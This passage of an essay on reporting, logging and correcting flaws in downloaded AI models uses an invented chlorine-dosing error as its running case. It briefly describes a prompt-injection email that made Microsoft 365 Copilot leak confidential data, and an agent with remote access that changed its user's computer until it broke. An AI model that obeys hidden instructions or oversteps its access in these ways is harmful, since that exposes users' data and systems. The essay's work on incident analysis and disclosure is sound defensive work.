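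Narrower rules can protect the act of reporting without excusing the conduct that someone reports.

| Rule | What it protects | What injured people can still do | Would it help with the chlorine near miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped fine for late reports | The company, from large penalties for past silence | Sue as before | Hardly, since no law required a report |
| Lower fine for finding, disclosing and correcting a violation | The company, from some penalties for the violation | Sue as before | Only if the dose broke a rule |
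| Bar on using an investigator's conclusions | The company, from having the official findings read out in court | Sue, using the facts and their own experts | Only if someone investigates |
| Bar on using a report against its sender | The utility, from its own words | Sue, using the server log and witnesses | Yes |
| Ban on punishing employees who report | The operator's job | Sue as before | Yes, if managers would rather keep quiet |
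| Immunity from damages | The company, from paying for harm | Little or nothing | Yes, at the victims' expense |

For near misses, the most promising option seems to be a bar on using a report against its sender, combined with protection for employees who report. At the French plant, an operator reported the third event when the managers did not. The bar would remove much of the €20,000 in legal and regulatory trouble that the utility expected from reporting. If it removed three-quarters, the total cost of reporting would fall from €25,000 to €10,000, the most that the utility would pay to avoid a 1% risk of a €1 million penalty. If no law required the report, a company that cared only about money would not spend even €10,000 on it. The utility would then report only out of goodwill or in return for something, such as prompt warnings about errors at other utilities.

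The bar on using reports as evidence should protect only the sender. The utility's report could not be used against the utility, but a victim could still use it to prove that the contractor had known about the danger. The contractor is a harder case because it both receives reports from utilities and sends its own to the developer. One solution is to protect the reports it sends only if it also investigates and warns its other customers within a fixed period, such as 90 days, so that the ten emails alone would not protect it.

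Victims would still lose some evidence. An engineer's candid account of why the system failed is often more convincing than a log, and a utility that had ignored its own earlier reports might escape a claim that those reports would have proved. How much this matters depends on what the law requires victims to prove. Where they have to prove carelessness, the case often centres on what the company knew. Under the EU directive, they have to prove only a defect and the damage it caused, and the model file and the log may be enough for that. A safe harbour for reports therefore weakens victims' claims less in Europe than in the United States.

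No rule about evidence would have removed the French managers' fear of a shutdown, and a safe harbour should not stop an authority from switching off something dangerous. Commercial fears would also remain. Etienne notes that British companies worried about losing contracts if they reported incidents, and a contractor bidding to supply 30 utilities would have the same worry. But suspending a dosing assistant is much less disruptive than suspending a chemical plant, because operators can work out the dose themselves, as they did before they had the model, without interrupting the water supply.

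## What evidence a local system can keep and send

Legal protection might persuade the utility to send a report, but knowing only that the model recommended ten times too much chlorine would not help the developer much. To find the cause, someone has to make the model recommend the wrong dose again, which requires details that do not appear on the operator's screen.

### What it takes to repeat a wrong answer

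An investigator needs the exact model file, and its name is not enough to identify it, because an uploader can replace a file without renaming it and several compressed versions may share one name. A standard program can compute the file's *digital fingerprint*, a string of 64 characters that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. If the utility's file and the developer's have the same fingerprint, they are the same file.

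The developer has never seen the fingerprint of the contractor's fine-tuned version and can tell from it only that the file is not one of the developer's own. So the report also needs the fingerprint of the original download and a description of how the contractor changed it, including the method and degree of compression.

The investigator also needs the system instructions, the text that the contractor's software places ahead of every question. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that a change to Grok's system instructions in May 2025 led the xAI chatbot to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Testing the weights alone would not have revealed the cause.

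The temperature setting controls how often the model chooses less likely words, and the random seed is a number that determines the sequence of random choices. With the same file, text, settings, software and hardware, the same seed usually gives the same answer. A developer who has the seed might need one run to see the chlorine error instead of hundreds. But processors round numbers, and the rounding can depend on what other requests they are handling. This can change a word early in an answer, which can change everything after it.

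The investigator also needs to know which tools and permissions the system had. Ezell and colleagues mention an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by using tools) that had remote access to its user's computer and changed it until it stopped working. The investigator also needs everything the operator typed or pasted in, the full answer, and what the operator did next. The operator's response shows what stopped the error from doing harm, though it does not help anyone repeat the error.

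Ezell and colleagues designed their framework for agents, but most of it also fits a model that only gives advice. They sort the causes of incidents into three groups. *System factors* come from how people built the model and the software around it. *Contextual factors* come from the particular task, such as a vague request or a misleading document. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term does not imply a human-like mind. At the utility, the fine-tuning data might have contained misplaced decimal points, the operator might have pasted in records from another reservoir, or the model might have confused the units in correct records.

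The contractor can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the original download gives the right dose for the same question, the fine-tuning or the compression probably caused the error. If the fine-tuned version also gives the right dose before compression, compression is the more likely cause. If the error disappears when the contractor removes the pasted records, something in them contributed to it. Each comparison may take hundreds of runs.

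Public accounts of AI failures rarely contain enough evidence to show why the system failed. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the published information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests or had recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. They recommend that a report include the system's exact version, its runtime settings and a redacted log, and that developers and deployers keep the complete logs for investigators who ask for them.

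### A report on the chlorine error

The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues published in 2026 lets people report an incident before they know all the facts. They can file an initial report and follow it up later, and they mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. They describe what the system did separately from what they think caused it.

The template suits harmful events better than flaws. It requires the reporter's surname and a type of harm, for which the utility would have to tick "other" and write "none". It has no separate fields for a fingerprint, a seed, the degree of compression or the wording of the question, although the same paper's guidelines for organisations include recording inputs, outputs and settings. The table below adds the missing items and fills them in for the invented case.

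| Item | The utility's record | Certainty | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Name of the night-shift operator | Known | Nothing |
| Time | Date and minute, from the server log | Known | Nothing |
| Model file | Fingerprints of the original download and the contractor's version | Known | The original's; the contractor's only if several customers use it |
| Changes | Fine-tuned on manuals and dosing records, then compressed to 4 bits per weight | Known | The methods, without the records |
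| Software and hardware | Serving program, its version and the processor | Known | All of it |
| System instructions | Two paragraphs that name the utility | Known | The text without the name |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, seed 90214 | Known | Both |
| Tools and permissions | Can search old dosing records; cannot control the pump | Known | All of it |
| Input | A question about tonight's dose, with a week of readings | Known | An invented equivalent |
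| Output | 20 milligrams per litre, when the right dose was 2 | Known | All of it |
| Human response | Rejected the advice and entered 2 | Known | All of it |
| Harm | None | Known | All of it |
| Frequency | About once in 200 answers | Estimated | The estimate and the number of test runs |
| Cause | Possibly a misread unit | Unknown | The guess, marked as one |

The developer can test for the flaw without any of the withheld items, provided that the invented question also triggers the error.

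### Keeping the last month on the machine

A recorder on the utility's server could preserve this evidence without sending anything. Each time the operator asks for a dose, the recorder saves the question, the answer, the settings and the dose the operator then enters. It deletes each record after 30 days. If the operator presses a button, or enters a dose that is at least five times the recommended dose or at most a fifth of it, the recorder copies the surrounding records to a folder that it does not delete. The contractor can later open the folder, remove anything private and export the rest.

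Similar software already exists for agents. NovaFabric, an open-source recorder, works without a server or a network connection. It saves each run as a folder of ordinary files and can export a signed copy for an auditor (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026). It can also replay a run using the saved results of supported tools, so an investigator can study why an agent deleted files without letting it delete them again.

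Recording takes little time or storage. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a prototype that saves eight kinds of information about each action, including what the model proposed, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed. The prototype added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. At 120 requests a day, that would be 22 megabytes a year for the utility, plus the text of the conversations. The structure also makes records easier to search. In a search for decisions by safety checks, every result from the structured records was relevant, compared with 1.3% of the results from a plain text search.

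Each record in the prototype contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so altering an old record breaks the chain. In tests on artificial workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. The owner of a server could still alter a record and rebuild the chain after it undetected, unless someone outside held a recent fingerprint. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their fingerprints on a blockchain, at $2.30 per 100,000 events. The staff of an isolated plant could print the latest 64-character fingerprint once a month and mail it to the contractor.

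Researchers disagree about whether to save the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Ezell and colleagues want it saved because it can reveal a false assumption, though they warn that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out, partly because its form varies between models and partly because model providers may forbid customers from logging it. The concern about providers' rules is weaker for downloaded weights, and the utility could keep the reasoning on its own disk without sending it to anyone. The reasoning seems worth keeping for an error that may have resulted from one misread unit.

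Neither recorder guarantees a complete record, so a missing entry is not evidence that nothing happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not promise that every event reaches their recorder. By default, NovaFabric lets the agent keep running if recording fails, which is sensible for a tool people rely on at work.

### Letting the user send the conversation

A feedback button lets the person who saw an error start a report, whereas a recorder holds evidence until someone asks for it. Apple's toolkit for apps that run a language model on the user's device includes a function for such feedback. According to Apple's *logFeedbackAttachment(sentiment:issues:desiredOutput:)*, the function puts the session's transcript into a file, with an optional rating, a category of problem, an explanation and the answer the model should have given. The function doesn't send the file, but the app's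 maker can save it and submit it to Apple through a separate program.

The transcript is the essential part of an incident report. *Foundation Models*, a page on Apple's developer forum, says that without a transcript Apple "can hardly take any action".

The contractor could build a similar button into the Dosing Assistant. The operator would press it, select "wrong dose" and type 2 as the right answer. In the morning, a supervisor would read the file, delete what should stay private and send the rest to the contractor, on a memory stick if the server has no connection. The operator would spend only a few seconds on the report, at a moment when somebody knows both the wrong answer and the right one. The operator would not have to find out who made the model.

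The developer needs the transcript more than any other evidence, but it is also what the utility is least willing to send. A supervisor who deletes all the readings to be safe may also delete the evidence of what caused the error.

### Sending a test in place of the conversation

The contractor can get around this by replacing the utility's readings with invented ones, as in the flaw report described earlier. If the model still gets the dose wrong, the contractor removes one part of the input at a time, putting back any part whose removal makes the error disappear, until only a short question remains. The contractor then runs that question several hundred times on its own version of the model and on the original download, and counts the wrong answers.

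The developer needs the counts of errors and runs to decide how many runs to make when trying to reproduce the error. Suppose the contractor gets 4 wrong answers in 800 runs, or 0.5%. If that were the true rate, about 600 runs would give the developer a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. But with so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14% to 1.3%. The same 95% chance would take about 2,200 runs at the lower rate and 230 at the higher one, so 600 could be too few.

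The FLARE-AI form from Longpre and colleagues has room for most of this. It opens with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already done harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which other questions appear. Every report must include six items: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and a timestamp. A full report can have up to 30 items, including steps to reproduce the flaw and supporting statistics. The contractor can download the report in a machine-readable format, so a developer who receives many reports can sort them by model automatically.

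The short version of the report takes little effort to complete, but a report with only the six compulsory items could leave out the test question, the seed and the compression. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the user accessed it, while most existing forms collect only the model's name. The paper's example report identifies a hosted model by name, version and web address. For a downloaded model, the fingerprint should be compulsory too.

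### What local software sends already

Some local software sends usage statistics that can include more than hardware details and signs that the program is running. vLLM reports whether a model is compressed but does not identify the model file, and it keeps a copy of the data on the machine for the deployer to read. Hugging Face's server program also reports the types of errors it encounters, with a trace of the code that led to them. TensorRT-LLM, a program for running models on NVIDIA's processors, sends configuration details, which NVIDIA's *Telemetry* lists in full. Downstream modifiers leave less evidence. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a fine-tuning library that sends one message each time someone sets up a training run.

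| Software | Default | What leaves the machine | Would the chlorine error show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | On | Hardware, software version, type of model, compression | No |
| Hugging Face's server program | On, inside a software container | Settings, start and stop signals, error types and traces | No, because the program did not fail |
| TensorRT-LLM | On | Up to 234 settings in one common configuration | No |
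| Ollama | May collect limited data | Version and request counts, without prompts or answers | No |
| TRL | On | Software version and type of training | No, because it reports on training only |
| Apple's toolkit | Nothing sent | The transcript, if someone submits it | Yes, if someone submits it |

NVIDIA's rule for what to collect would suit incident reporting. The software automatically captures only numbers and choices from fixed lists, and it excludes free text unless the programmers have approved a list of permitted values. None of the 234 settings records whether an answer was right, but the rule could safely cover a count of rejected answers, since a count cannot contain a patient's name.

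### Counting failures without exposing anyone

Even a count can be sensitive when it comes from one person's phone. That person may not want a company to know, for example, that a health app gave them dangerous advice. *Randomised response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects, protects people by making some of the answers false.

Suppose the company asks each phone whether its user rejected a medicine dose from the model this month. The phone works out the true answer, then sends it with probability *p* and otherwise sends the opposite. The company cannot tell whether any particular "yes" is true, but it knows *p* and can use it to correct the total.

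A privacy parameter, ε, sets the probability of telling the truth:

*p* = e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

A smaller ε gives more privacy, and at zero the answers are completely random. With ε = 1, *p* is 0.73, so a phone that had the failure is 2.7 times as likely to send "yes" as one that did not. If one phone in 1,000 has had the failure, a "yes" from a particular phone raises the chance that it had the failure from 0.1% to only 0.27%.

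Let *r* be the true share of phones with the failure. The share that answer "yes" is

*y* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*),

and so the company can estimate the failure rate as

*r* = (*y* − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1).

For *n* phones, the standard error of this estimate, a measure of its typical random error, is

√(*y*(1 − *y*) / *n*) / (2*p* − 1).

If *r* is 0.1%, *y* is 0.2694. To bring the standard error down to 0.05%, the company needs

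*n* = (0.2694 × 0.7306) / (0.4621² × 0.0005²) ≈ 3.7 million phones.

The number is so large because false "yes" answers far outnumber real failures. If none of the 3.7 million phones had the failure, about 995,000 would still send a "yes". A failure rate of 0.1% adds only 1,700 to that total, while chance alone typically moves it by about 850. If every phone sent its true answer, 4,000 phones would be enough.

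With 2,000 utilities, the standard error would be 2.1 percentage points, 21 times the failure rate itself. More common events would be easier to detect. If each utility catches a badly wrong dose every two years on average, as in the earlier example, about 12% of utilities would have at least one in any quarter. Randomised answers could show that share rising to 22% if a new version doubled the error rate, though much less clearly than exact counts would. Repeated answers also weaken privacy. After four quarterly answers, each with ε = 1, the factor of 2.7 could become 55.

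The method therefore suits an app on millions of phones but not a few thousand servers. Utilities would do better to send exact counts to a body they trust, such as their trade association, which could add them up and pass on only the totals.

### Where these methods fail

Anyone who runs open-source software can remove its reporting code, and vLLM documents three ways to turn its statistics off. Removing the code does little to hinder the search for flaws. If nine in ten of the 2,000 utilities removed it, the other 200 would still have about 100 near misses a year to report. But removal makes it much harder to estimate failure rates, because utilities that keep the code may differ from those that remove it, and nobody can correct for that difference from outside. People who use a model to cause harm would also remove the code.

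Keeping logs creates a risk that they will leak or that a court will demand them. Deleting them after 30 days reduces the risk, although a company that expects a lawsuit may have to stop deleting them. Bindschaedler and colleagues' method can encrypt each event with its own key, so a deployer could show an auditor three events out of a thousand. They acknowledge that anyone who obtained the key for a whole batch, for example through a subpoena, could read everything in it. Replacing names with codes also leaves some risk, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from such data. The utility's logs contain few personal details, so the benefit of keeping them probably outweighs the risk. The objection to keeping full conversations still applies to a hospital, which may be able to offer no more than a test case with an invented patient.

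Failure to reproduce an output is a more serious problem for hosted models than for local ones. Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that running a hosted model again is a new experiment, because the company may have changed the model. The weights on the utility's disk are the same as on the night of the error. Random sampling still makes answers vary, but an error rate over several hundred runs is good evidence even if no single answer recurs. This variation is a serious obstacle only for very rare errors. An error that occurs once in a million runs would take about three million runs to find with 95% confidence, or nearly six months at five seconds each.

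Reports can also be false. A digital signature proves who signed a record, but whoever controls the server can make the recorder save an invented event. As with anonymous reports, developers can test whether a claimed flaw exists, but not whether a claimed event happened. Private counts are the easiest to fake. About 2,300 fake phones that always answered "yes" would double the apparent failure rate among 3.7 million phones.

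The hardest objection to answer is that small deployers lack staff. The utility can pay its contractor to write test cases, but a landscaper with a model on a laptop has nobody to write them and will not learn NovaFabric's 150 main commands. Small developers may struggle to receive reports, since Longpre and colleagues expect them to find it harder to connect their systems to machine-readable ones. The makers of programs such as vLLM and Ollama could do much of this work for everyone, because their software already handles the model file, the settings, the question and the answer. They could add a command that saves all four to a file, along with the fingerprint, without sending anything. The landscaper would still have to notice that the weedkiller was ten times too strong and choose to send the file.

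## Turning reports into fixes that reach every copy

Suppose the contractor sends the developer a report on the chlorine error, with a test question that reproduces it. The report alone doesn't make any of the 2,000 utilities running the model safer. Somebody still has to complete the later steps of the learning loop, from finding the cause to telling the utilities, and check that the correction worked. Chemical companies, which have decades of experience with this work, do the last steps worst.

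### How chemical companies forget

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, thought that organisations have no memory. His book *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) uses detailed cases to show similar accidents recurring within the same companies. The people who remember an accident change jobs or retire, taking what they learned with them.

*Accidents of the Next 15 Years?* (Kletz, 2008) describes Kletz's own newsletter, which began in 1968 with about 30 readers and reached about 2,500 by the mid-1970s, including competitors, universities and the regulator. Companies let Kletz describe their accidents because he left out where they had happened. He believed that anyone with information that might prevent an accident had a moral duty to pass it on. He also had a commercial reason, since competitors who copied ICI's precautions would have to spend as much on safety as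 ICI did. After Kletz retired, a successor continued the newsletter for 18 months, and it ended when the successor retired early. In 2008, most of the kinds of accident it had described were still happening.

People can also receive a lesson and not apply it. After a fire at Feyzin in France killed 18 people in 1966, one company wrote standards for equipment that handled liquefied petroleum gas, publicised them, inspected its plants and spent £30,000 improving one of them. Somebody later fitted that plant with a brass valve meant for domestic water systems. Neither the person who installed it nor those who used it or walked past it noticed anything wrong until it leaked.

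Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, studied where organisations fail to learn from incidents. They divided learning into 11 steps in four stages (investigating, planning, intervening and evaluating) and emailed a survey to the 2,200 members of a Dutch society of safety professionals. They received 649 responses, some through personal contacts, and analysed 303 complete ones from seven sectors, including 76 from the chemical industry. When asked for the main bottleneck in their organisation, 20% of respondents named evaluation, the final step, and 19% named reporting, the first. Almost all the organisations (98%) had formal arrangements for reporting incidents, but only 53% had them for evaluating the actions they took in response.

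The share of respondents who thought their organisation performed a stage well fell from 65% for investigating to 60% for planning, 51% for intervening and 38% for evaluating. Drupsteen and colleagues multiplied these figures:

0.65 × 0.60 × 0.51 × 0.38 ≈ 0.076.

They concluded that organisations use less than 10% of their potential to learn. This calculation is shaky because it treats 65% of respondents as if they were 65% of lessons. Organisations that investigate well probably also tend to plan well, so as many as 38% might do all four stages well. The decline from stage to stage is better evidence than the product of the percentages, although safety professionals often carry out investigations themselves and may have rated that stage too highly.

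Researchers who visited three companies saw how the later stages fail. Planned actions got lost among the many others that came out of audits and earlier incidents. Whoever had time and money decided what was done first, so the companies made quick repairs before dealing with complicated causes. The researchers found no case in which anyone had checked whether an action prevented further incidents.

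Companies now have better ways to share lessons than a typed newsletter. The European Process Safety Centre (EPSC) offers learning sheets in 19 languages and reported in 2023 that its subscription list was growing every year. It also lets participating companies compare incident rates and common causes anonymously. But the number of subscribers doesn't show how many plants change anything after receiving a lesson. Cowley's *Learning lessons from chemical incidents* quotes a 2020 Dutch government report, which found that "the same safety functions usually fail" each year, as they had in the previous decade.

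### Tracking a recommendation until it closes

The US Chemical Safety Board has a remedy for forgotten actions. According to CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates*, its staff monitor each recommendation from the day the Board issues it, evaluate the recipient's response and propose a status, on which the Board votes. In fiscal 2025 the Board issued 25 recommendations and closed 51, as Safety+Health reported. By late 2026 it had closed 932 of the 1,061 it had ever issued, or 88%, according to CSB. (Closed does not always mean carried out, because the Board also closes recommendations that recipients refuse or that no longer apply.)

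The Board cannot fine a company for ignoring a recommendation, but it can put public pressure on the company. It issued nine recommendations to Didion Milling after an explosion in 2017. In August 2025 it publicly criticised the company for acting on none of them, and by September Didion had described what it had done or planned to do about all nine, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2025). Publicity works less well on slower bodies. A 2003 recommendation to change the International Fire Code is still open, although the code's publisher says it plans to act.

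Someone could keep a similar public list of flaws in released models, showing whether the developer had corrected the weights and which contractors had updated their products. The list would need an organization that could maintain it for the long term. AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026) notes that the Board has been short of members since July 2025, and the Board can't close a recommendation without a vote.

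### Sorting reports and choosing what to change

A developer that receives 500 reports a month cannot run several hundred tests on each. It has to rank them by how much harm the error could do, how many copies probably have it, and how likely a person is to catch it. Advice to use 3 milligrams of chlorine when the right dose is 2 could deserve more attention than advice to use 20, because a person is less likely to notice the smaller error.

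Grouping reports matters as much as ranking them. If 30 contractors have each fine-tuned the same model, their files have 30 different digital fingerprints, and one flaw could look like 30 rare ones. The developer should therefore group reports by the model originally downloaded. Flaws can also spread from one developer's models to another's. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. They let people send one FLARE-AI report to several developers at once, but leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning for future work.

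A correction can sound sensible and have no effect. One of Kletz's newsletters described a machine that filled drums and was supposed to shut a valve at a set weight. One day the valve stayed open and the liquid splashed a worker. The company proposed testing the mechanism every two weeks. But the machine filled 700 drums a week, and each fill already tested the mechanism, so a failure would almost certainly make a drum overflow before an inspector found it. Kletz preferred the investigators' other suggestion, to look regularly for wear.

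The contractor could make the same kind of mistake by asking the model only 20 test questions before each release. If the chlorine error occurs once in 200 answers, those questions have about a 10% chance of revealing it. Checking that a correction worked takes far more runs. If the new version makes no errors in 600 runs, the contractor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, which was the rate before the correction. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 runs without an error. The contractor should also test other kinds of advice, since retraining that fixes chlorine doses might introduce errors in fluoride doses.

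### How far each correction travels

| Correction | Who has to act | Does it reach fine-tuned versions? | Effect on the chlorine error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | The developer, then every contractor and utility | Only if contractors repeat their fine-tuning | Could remove the cause |
| Add-on patch for the weights | The developer, then whoever maintains each copy | Sometimes | Unknown |
| Filter in the surrounding software | The contractor | Yes, in its own product | Blocks 20 but may let 3 through |
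| Changed system instructions | The contractor | Yes, in its own product | May make the error rarer |
| Usage warning | The developer or hosting site, then the reader | Only if the reader knows which model they have | Operators may check doses more carefully |
| Withdrawal from a hosting site | The uploader or the site | No | Prevents some new downloads |

New weights are the most thorough correction and the hardest to distribute. The contractor has to fine-tune, compress and test the model again before any utility benefits. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) suggests how much work that can be. It examined the changes programmers made to open-source applications when a company retired the hosted model behind them. Applications that relied only on prompts needed a median of six added lines of code, while those that used fine-tuning needed nearly 700.

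An add-on patch might avoid much of this. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, built one for a different problem: fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They compared the original model's internal activity on different kinds of prompts to find a direction associated with safe behaviour, and packaged it as a small change to the weights. People can add this change to any fine-tuned version of the same original, without retraining, and remove it later.

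Han and Takahashi scored models on harmful requests, misuse for cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability. Eight relatives of one small Llama model scored an average of 4.2 points lower than the original, and the patch restored about 2.3 of those points, or 55%. In a family of Qwen models, it restored about 36% of the loss, with a sharper trade-off between refusing harmful requests and staying useful. The method may not work on the chlorine error, because a misplaced decimal point is very different from a broad tendency to refuse. But the results do show that a developer's single correction can partly work on versions that other people trained.

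The best immediate fix for the utility is probably a filter. The contractor could make the Dosing Assistant reject any dose more than twice the previous day's, which works with any model and does not require knowing the cause. However, the filter would help only the contractor's customers. It could also hide the flaw from operators, who would no longer see absurd figures and might trust plausible ones more, so it should count the doses it rejects.

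Withdrawing a model leaves every downloaded copy in place and can also remove the page where people would have found a warning. A hosting site would do better to stop downloads but keep the page.

### Why old versions keep running

Withdrawal is much more effective for hosted models because applications that use them stop working. Kim estimates that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, although companies had announced the dates in advance. Programmers evidently responded to the failure more than to the announcement. A model on the utility's own server will keep answering questions for as long as the hardware lasts, so no such failure will push programmers to replace it.

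Developers cannot count how many people have replaced flawed downloaded weights with corrected ones. The closest evidence concerns security flaws in model files and in the software that runs them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on the Hugging Face site that a public database had flagged as dangerous, for example because opening the file could run hidden code. Public programming projects mentioned 3,757 of these models (22%), and 1,239 applications hosted on the site mentioned 657 (4%). One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of text, had 24 fine-tuned descendants, of which only four had moved to a safer file format.

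A mention in a project does not prove that anyone runs the model, and the most-mentioned model was a dummy for automated tests. Still, in the recurring code patterns they studied, Nguyen and colleagues found no sign that programmers checked where a flagged model came from. The warnings stayed on the models' own pages and did not accompany the models as they spread.

*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) recorded which versions of Ollama were running on servers left open to the internet. From October 2025, the second or third most common version was a 2024 release that predates the fix for a known security hole. It accounted for 17,900 to 37,202 observations a month. Each observation is one internet address on one day, so that is roughly 600 to 1,200 addresses a day on average. Owners who leave a server open are probably less careful than most, and some of the servers may be decoys that security researchers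 set up to attract attackers.

Download counts also suggest that users are slow to update. After Keras, a library for building models, received critical security patches, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer versions, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). Automated systems may account for many of these downloads, so the counts are weak evidence.

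Keeping an old version can be reasonable. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) suggests that a version an organisation has tested and adjusted its prompts for can remain a stable baseline after stronger ones appear. The utility knows of one error in its current model and none in the replacement, though the replacement may have errors too. Telling the utility that a new version exists gives it little reason to switch. It also needs to know that the old one can recommend ten times too much chlorine.

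How fast utilities switch makes a large difference. In the earlier example, the flaw caused two serious events a year across 2,000 utilities. If 5% of the utilities still running the old version replace it each month, 54% will still have it after a year, and the whole group can expect about 1.5 serious events during that year. If 20% replace it each month, 7% will still have it, and the expected number falls to about 0.8.

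### Getting a warning to the people who hold copies

Hosting sites are the obvious place for a warning. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, an uploader can name a newer version on an old model's page, and the site then displays a banner linking to the latest version. But the page's owner has to make or approve that change. In *Point to newer version*, a Hugging Face employee, victor, wrote the change for someone else's model and had to leave it for approval. An owner who has gone bankrupt or lost interest is unlikely to approve such a change. Even if the banner appears, the contractor may not see it, having had no reason to visit the page since downloading the model two years ago.

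A safety data sheet lists a chemical product's hazards and the precautions to take. Article 31 of REACH requires a supplier that learns of a new hazard to update the sheet without delay and send the new version to everyone who received the product in the previous 12 months.

A recent American accident led to changes in these sheets. In November 2024 a sugar ingredient decomposed in a reactor at Givaudan's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, and the reactor burst. The Chemical Safety Board asked a molasses supplier to add the decomposition temperature, and the consequences of exceeding it, to its data sheets for invert sugar. It also asked a trade association to alert makers of corn syrup and request the same change. The Board published both recommendations in May 2026 and has already closed them as acceptably completed. Customers who read the data sheets that come with their syrup can now learn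 about the hazard even if they never heard of the explosion.

The contractor could easily follow the European rule because it knows which utilities bought its system, but the developer could not. Some developers make people log in and accept terms before downloading a model, but the resulting list of accounts omits anyone who got the file from someone else. The 12-month limit would also suit models badly, because model files don't get used up.

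Warnings could instead go on a public list that the software running the model checks. Each entry would contain the fingerprint of an affected file, a description of the danger and the available corrections. Ollama or the Dosing Assistant could download the entire list every night and compare it with the files on the machine. Because everyone would download the same list, the download would not reveal which models the utility runs. At one kilobyte per entry, a list as long as Nguyen and colleagues' would be about 17 megabytes, so staff at an isolated plant could bring it in on a memory stick once a month.

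Fine-tuning and compression change a file's fingerprint, so the contractor's version would not match. The software would also need a record of the file's ancestors. Hugging Face lets uploaders record which model theirs came from and uses this to draw a family tree, but a contractor's private version never appears there, so the contractor would have to store the original's fingerprint alongside its own file. A match with an ancestor would mean only that the flaw may be present, since fine-tuning can remove flaws. The contractor could check by running the test question, if the entry included it.

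Software security already has many of the tools for this. The CVE system gives each publicly known vulnerability its own number, and scanning programs can compare the components on a machine with a downloaded list of them. Longpre and colleagues designed their reports to be compatible with CVE. But CVE covers only security weaknesses, so the chlorine error would need a broader list. Identifying a problem also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, as the flagged models on Hugging Face show. The Dosing Assistant should therefore show a serious warning to the operator as well as the administrator, and perhaps display a reminder if nobody has updated its list for three months.

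### When publishing a flaw helps attackers

The chlorine error is safe to publish in full. Knowing that a model sometimes misplaces a decimal point gives nobody a new way to cause harm, since a malicious employee could already type 20 into the pump control. But if a hidden sentence in a supplier's email could make the model recommend a dangerous dose, an exact description of the flaw would help attackers as well as contractors, and attackers could use it against every uncorrected copy.

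Whether to publish the details of a flaw depends on how much faster people would install the fix if they were public. Suppose that each month 5% of the copies still vulnerable get the fix if the developer keeps the details secret, and 20% if it publishes them. The average copy then stays vulnerable for 20 months if the details are secret and five months if they are public. Publishing reduces total harm if attacks on each vulnerable copy become less than four times as frequent.

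Abandoned copies weaken this argument. If a tenth of all copies never get the correction, the average copy is vulnerable for about 23 months out of five years with secrecy and 10.5 months with publication. Publishing is then worthwhile only if it multiplies the frequency of attacks by less than about 2.2.

*Staged disclosure* is meant to keep the speed of public disclosure without enabling attacks. Security researchers commonly give a software maker a fixed period, such as 90 days, to prepare a fix before they publish. For a released model, the developer and the contractors it knows of could use this time to make and test a fix. The developer would then issue a public warning that gives the fingerprints of affected models, the danger and the remedy, but withholds the sentence that triggers the flaw until it publishes the full details later.

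Details of a flaw can leak at each stage between the report and the fix. Reporters sometimes publish first, and recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether this has happened or is about to. Only two of the 12 reporting systems surveyed included a question about this on their forms. A central store of uncorrected flaws would attract attackers. Attackers can also learn from comparing corrected weights with the old ones, and a patch can reveal even more. Han and Takahashi warn that their safety patches could be misused if published, since related methods already use directions like those in the patches to make models refuse less.

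The last stage is the hardest to schedule, because vulnerable copies may never disappear. Keeping the details secret forever would leave small contractors unable to test their own versions, and determined attackers might find the trigger anyway. A reasonable compromise is to set the publication date in advance and allow longer for flaws that could injure people. Before that date, the developer could share the test with contractors whose identity it can check. The developer should also release a filter that contractors can install without the new weights. It should come out with the first public warning, since it may be the only fix many old copies ever receive.
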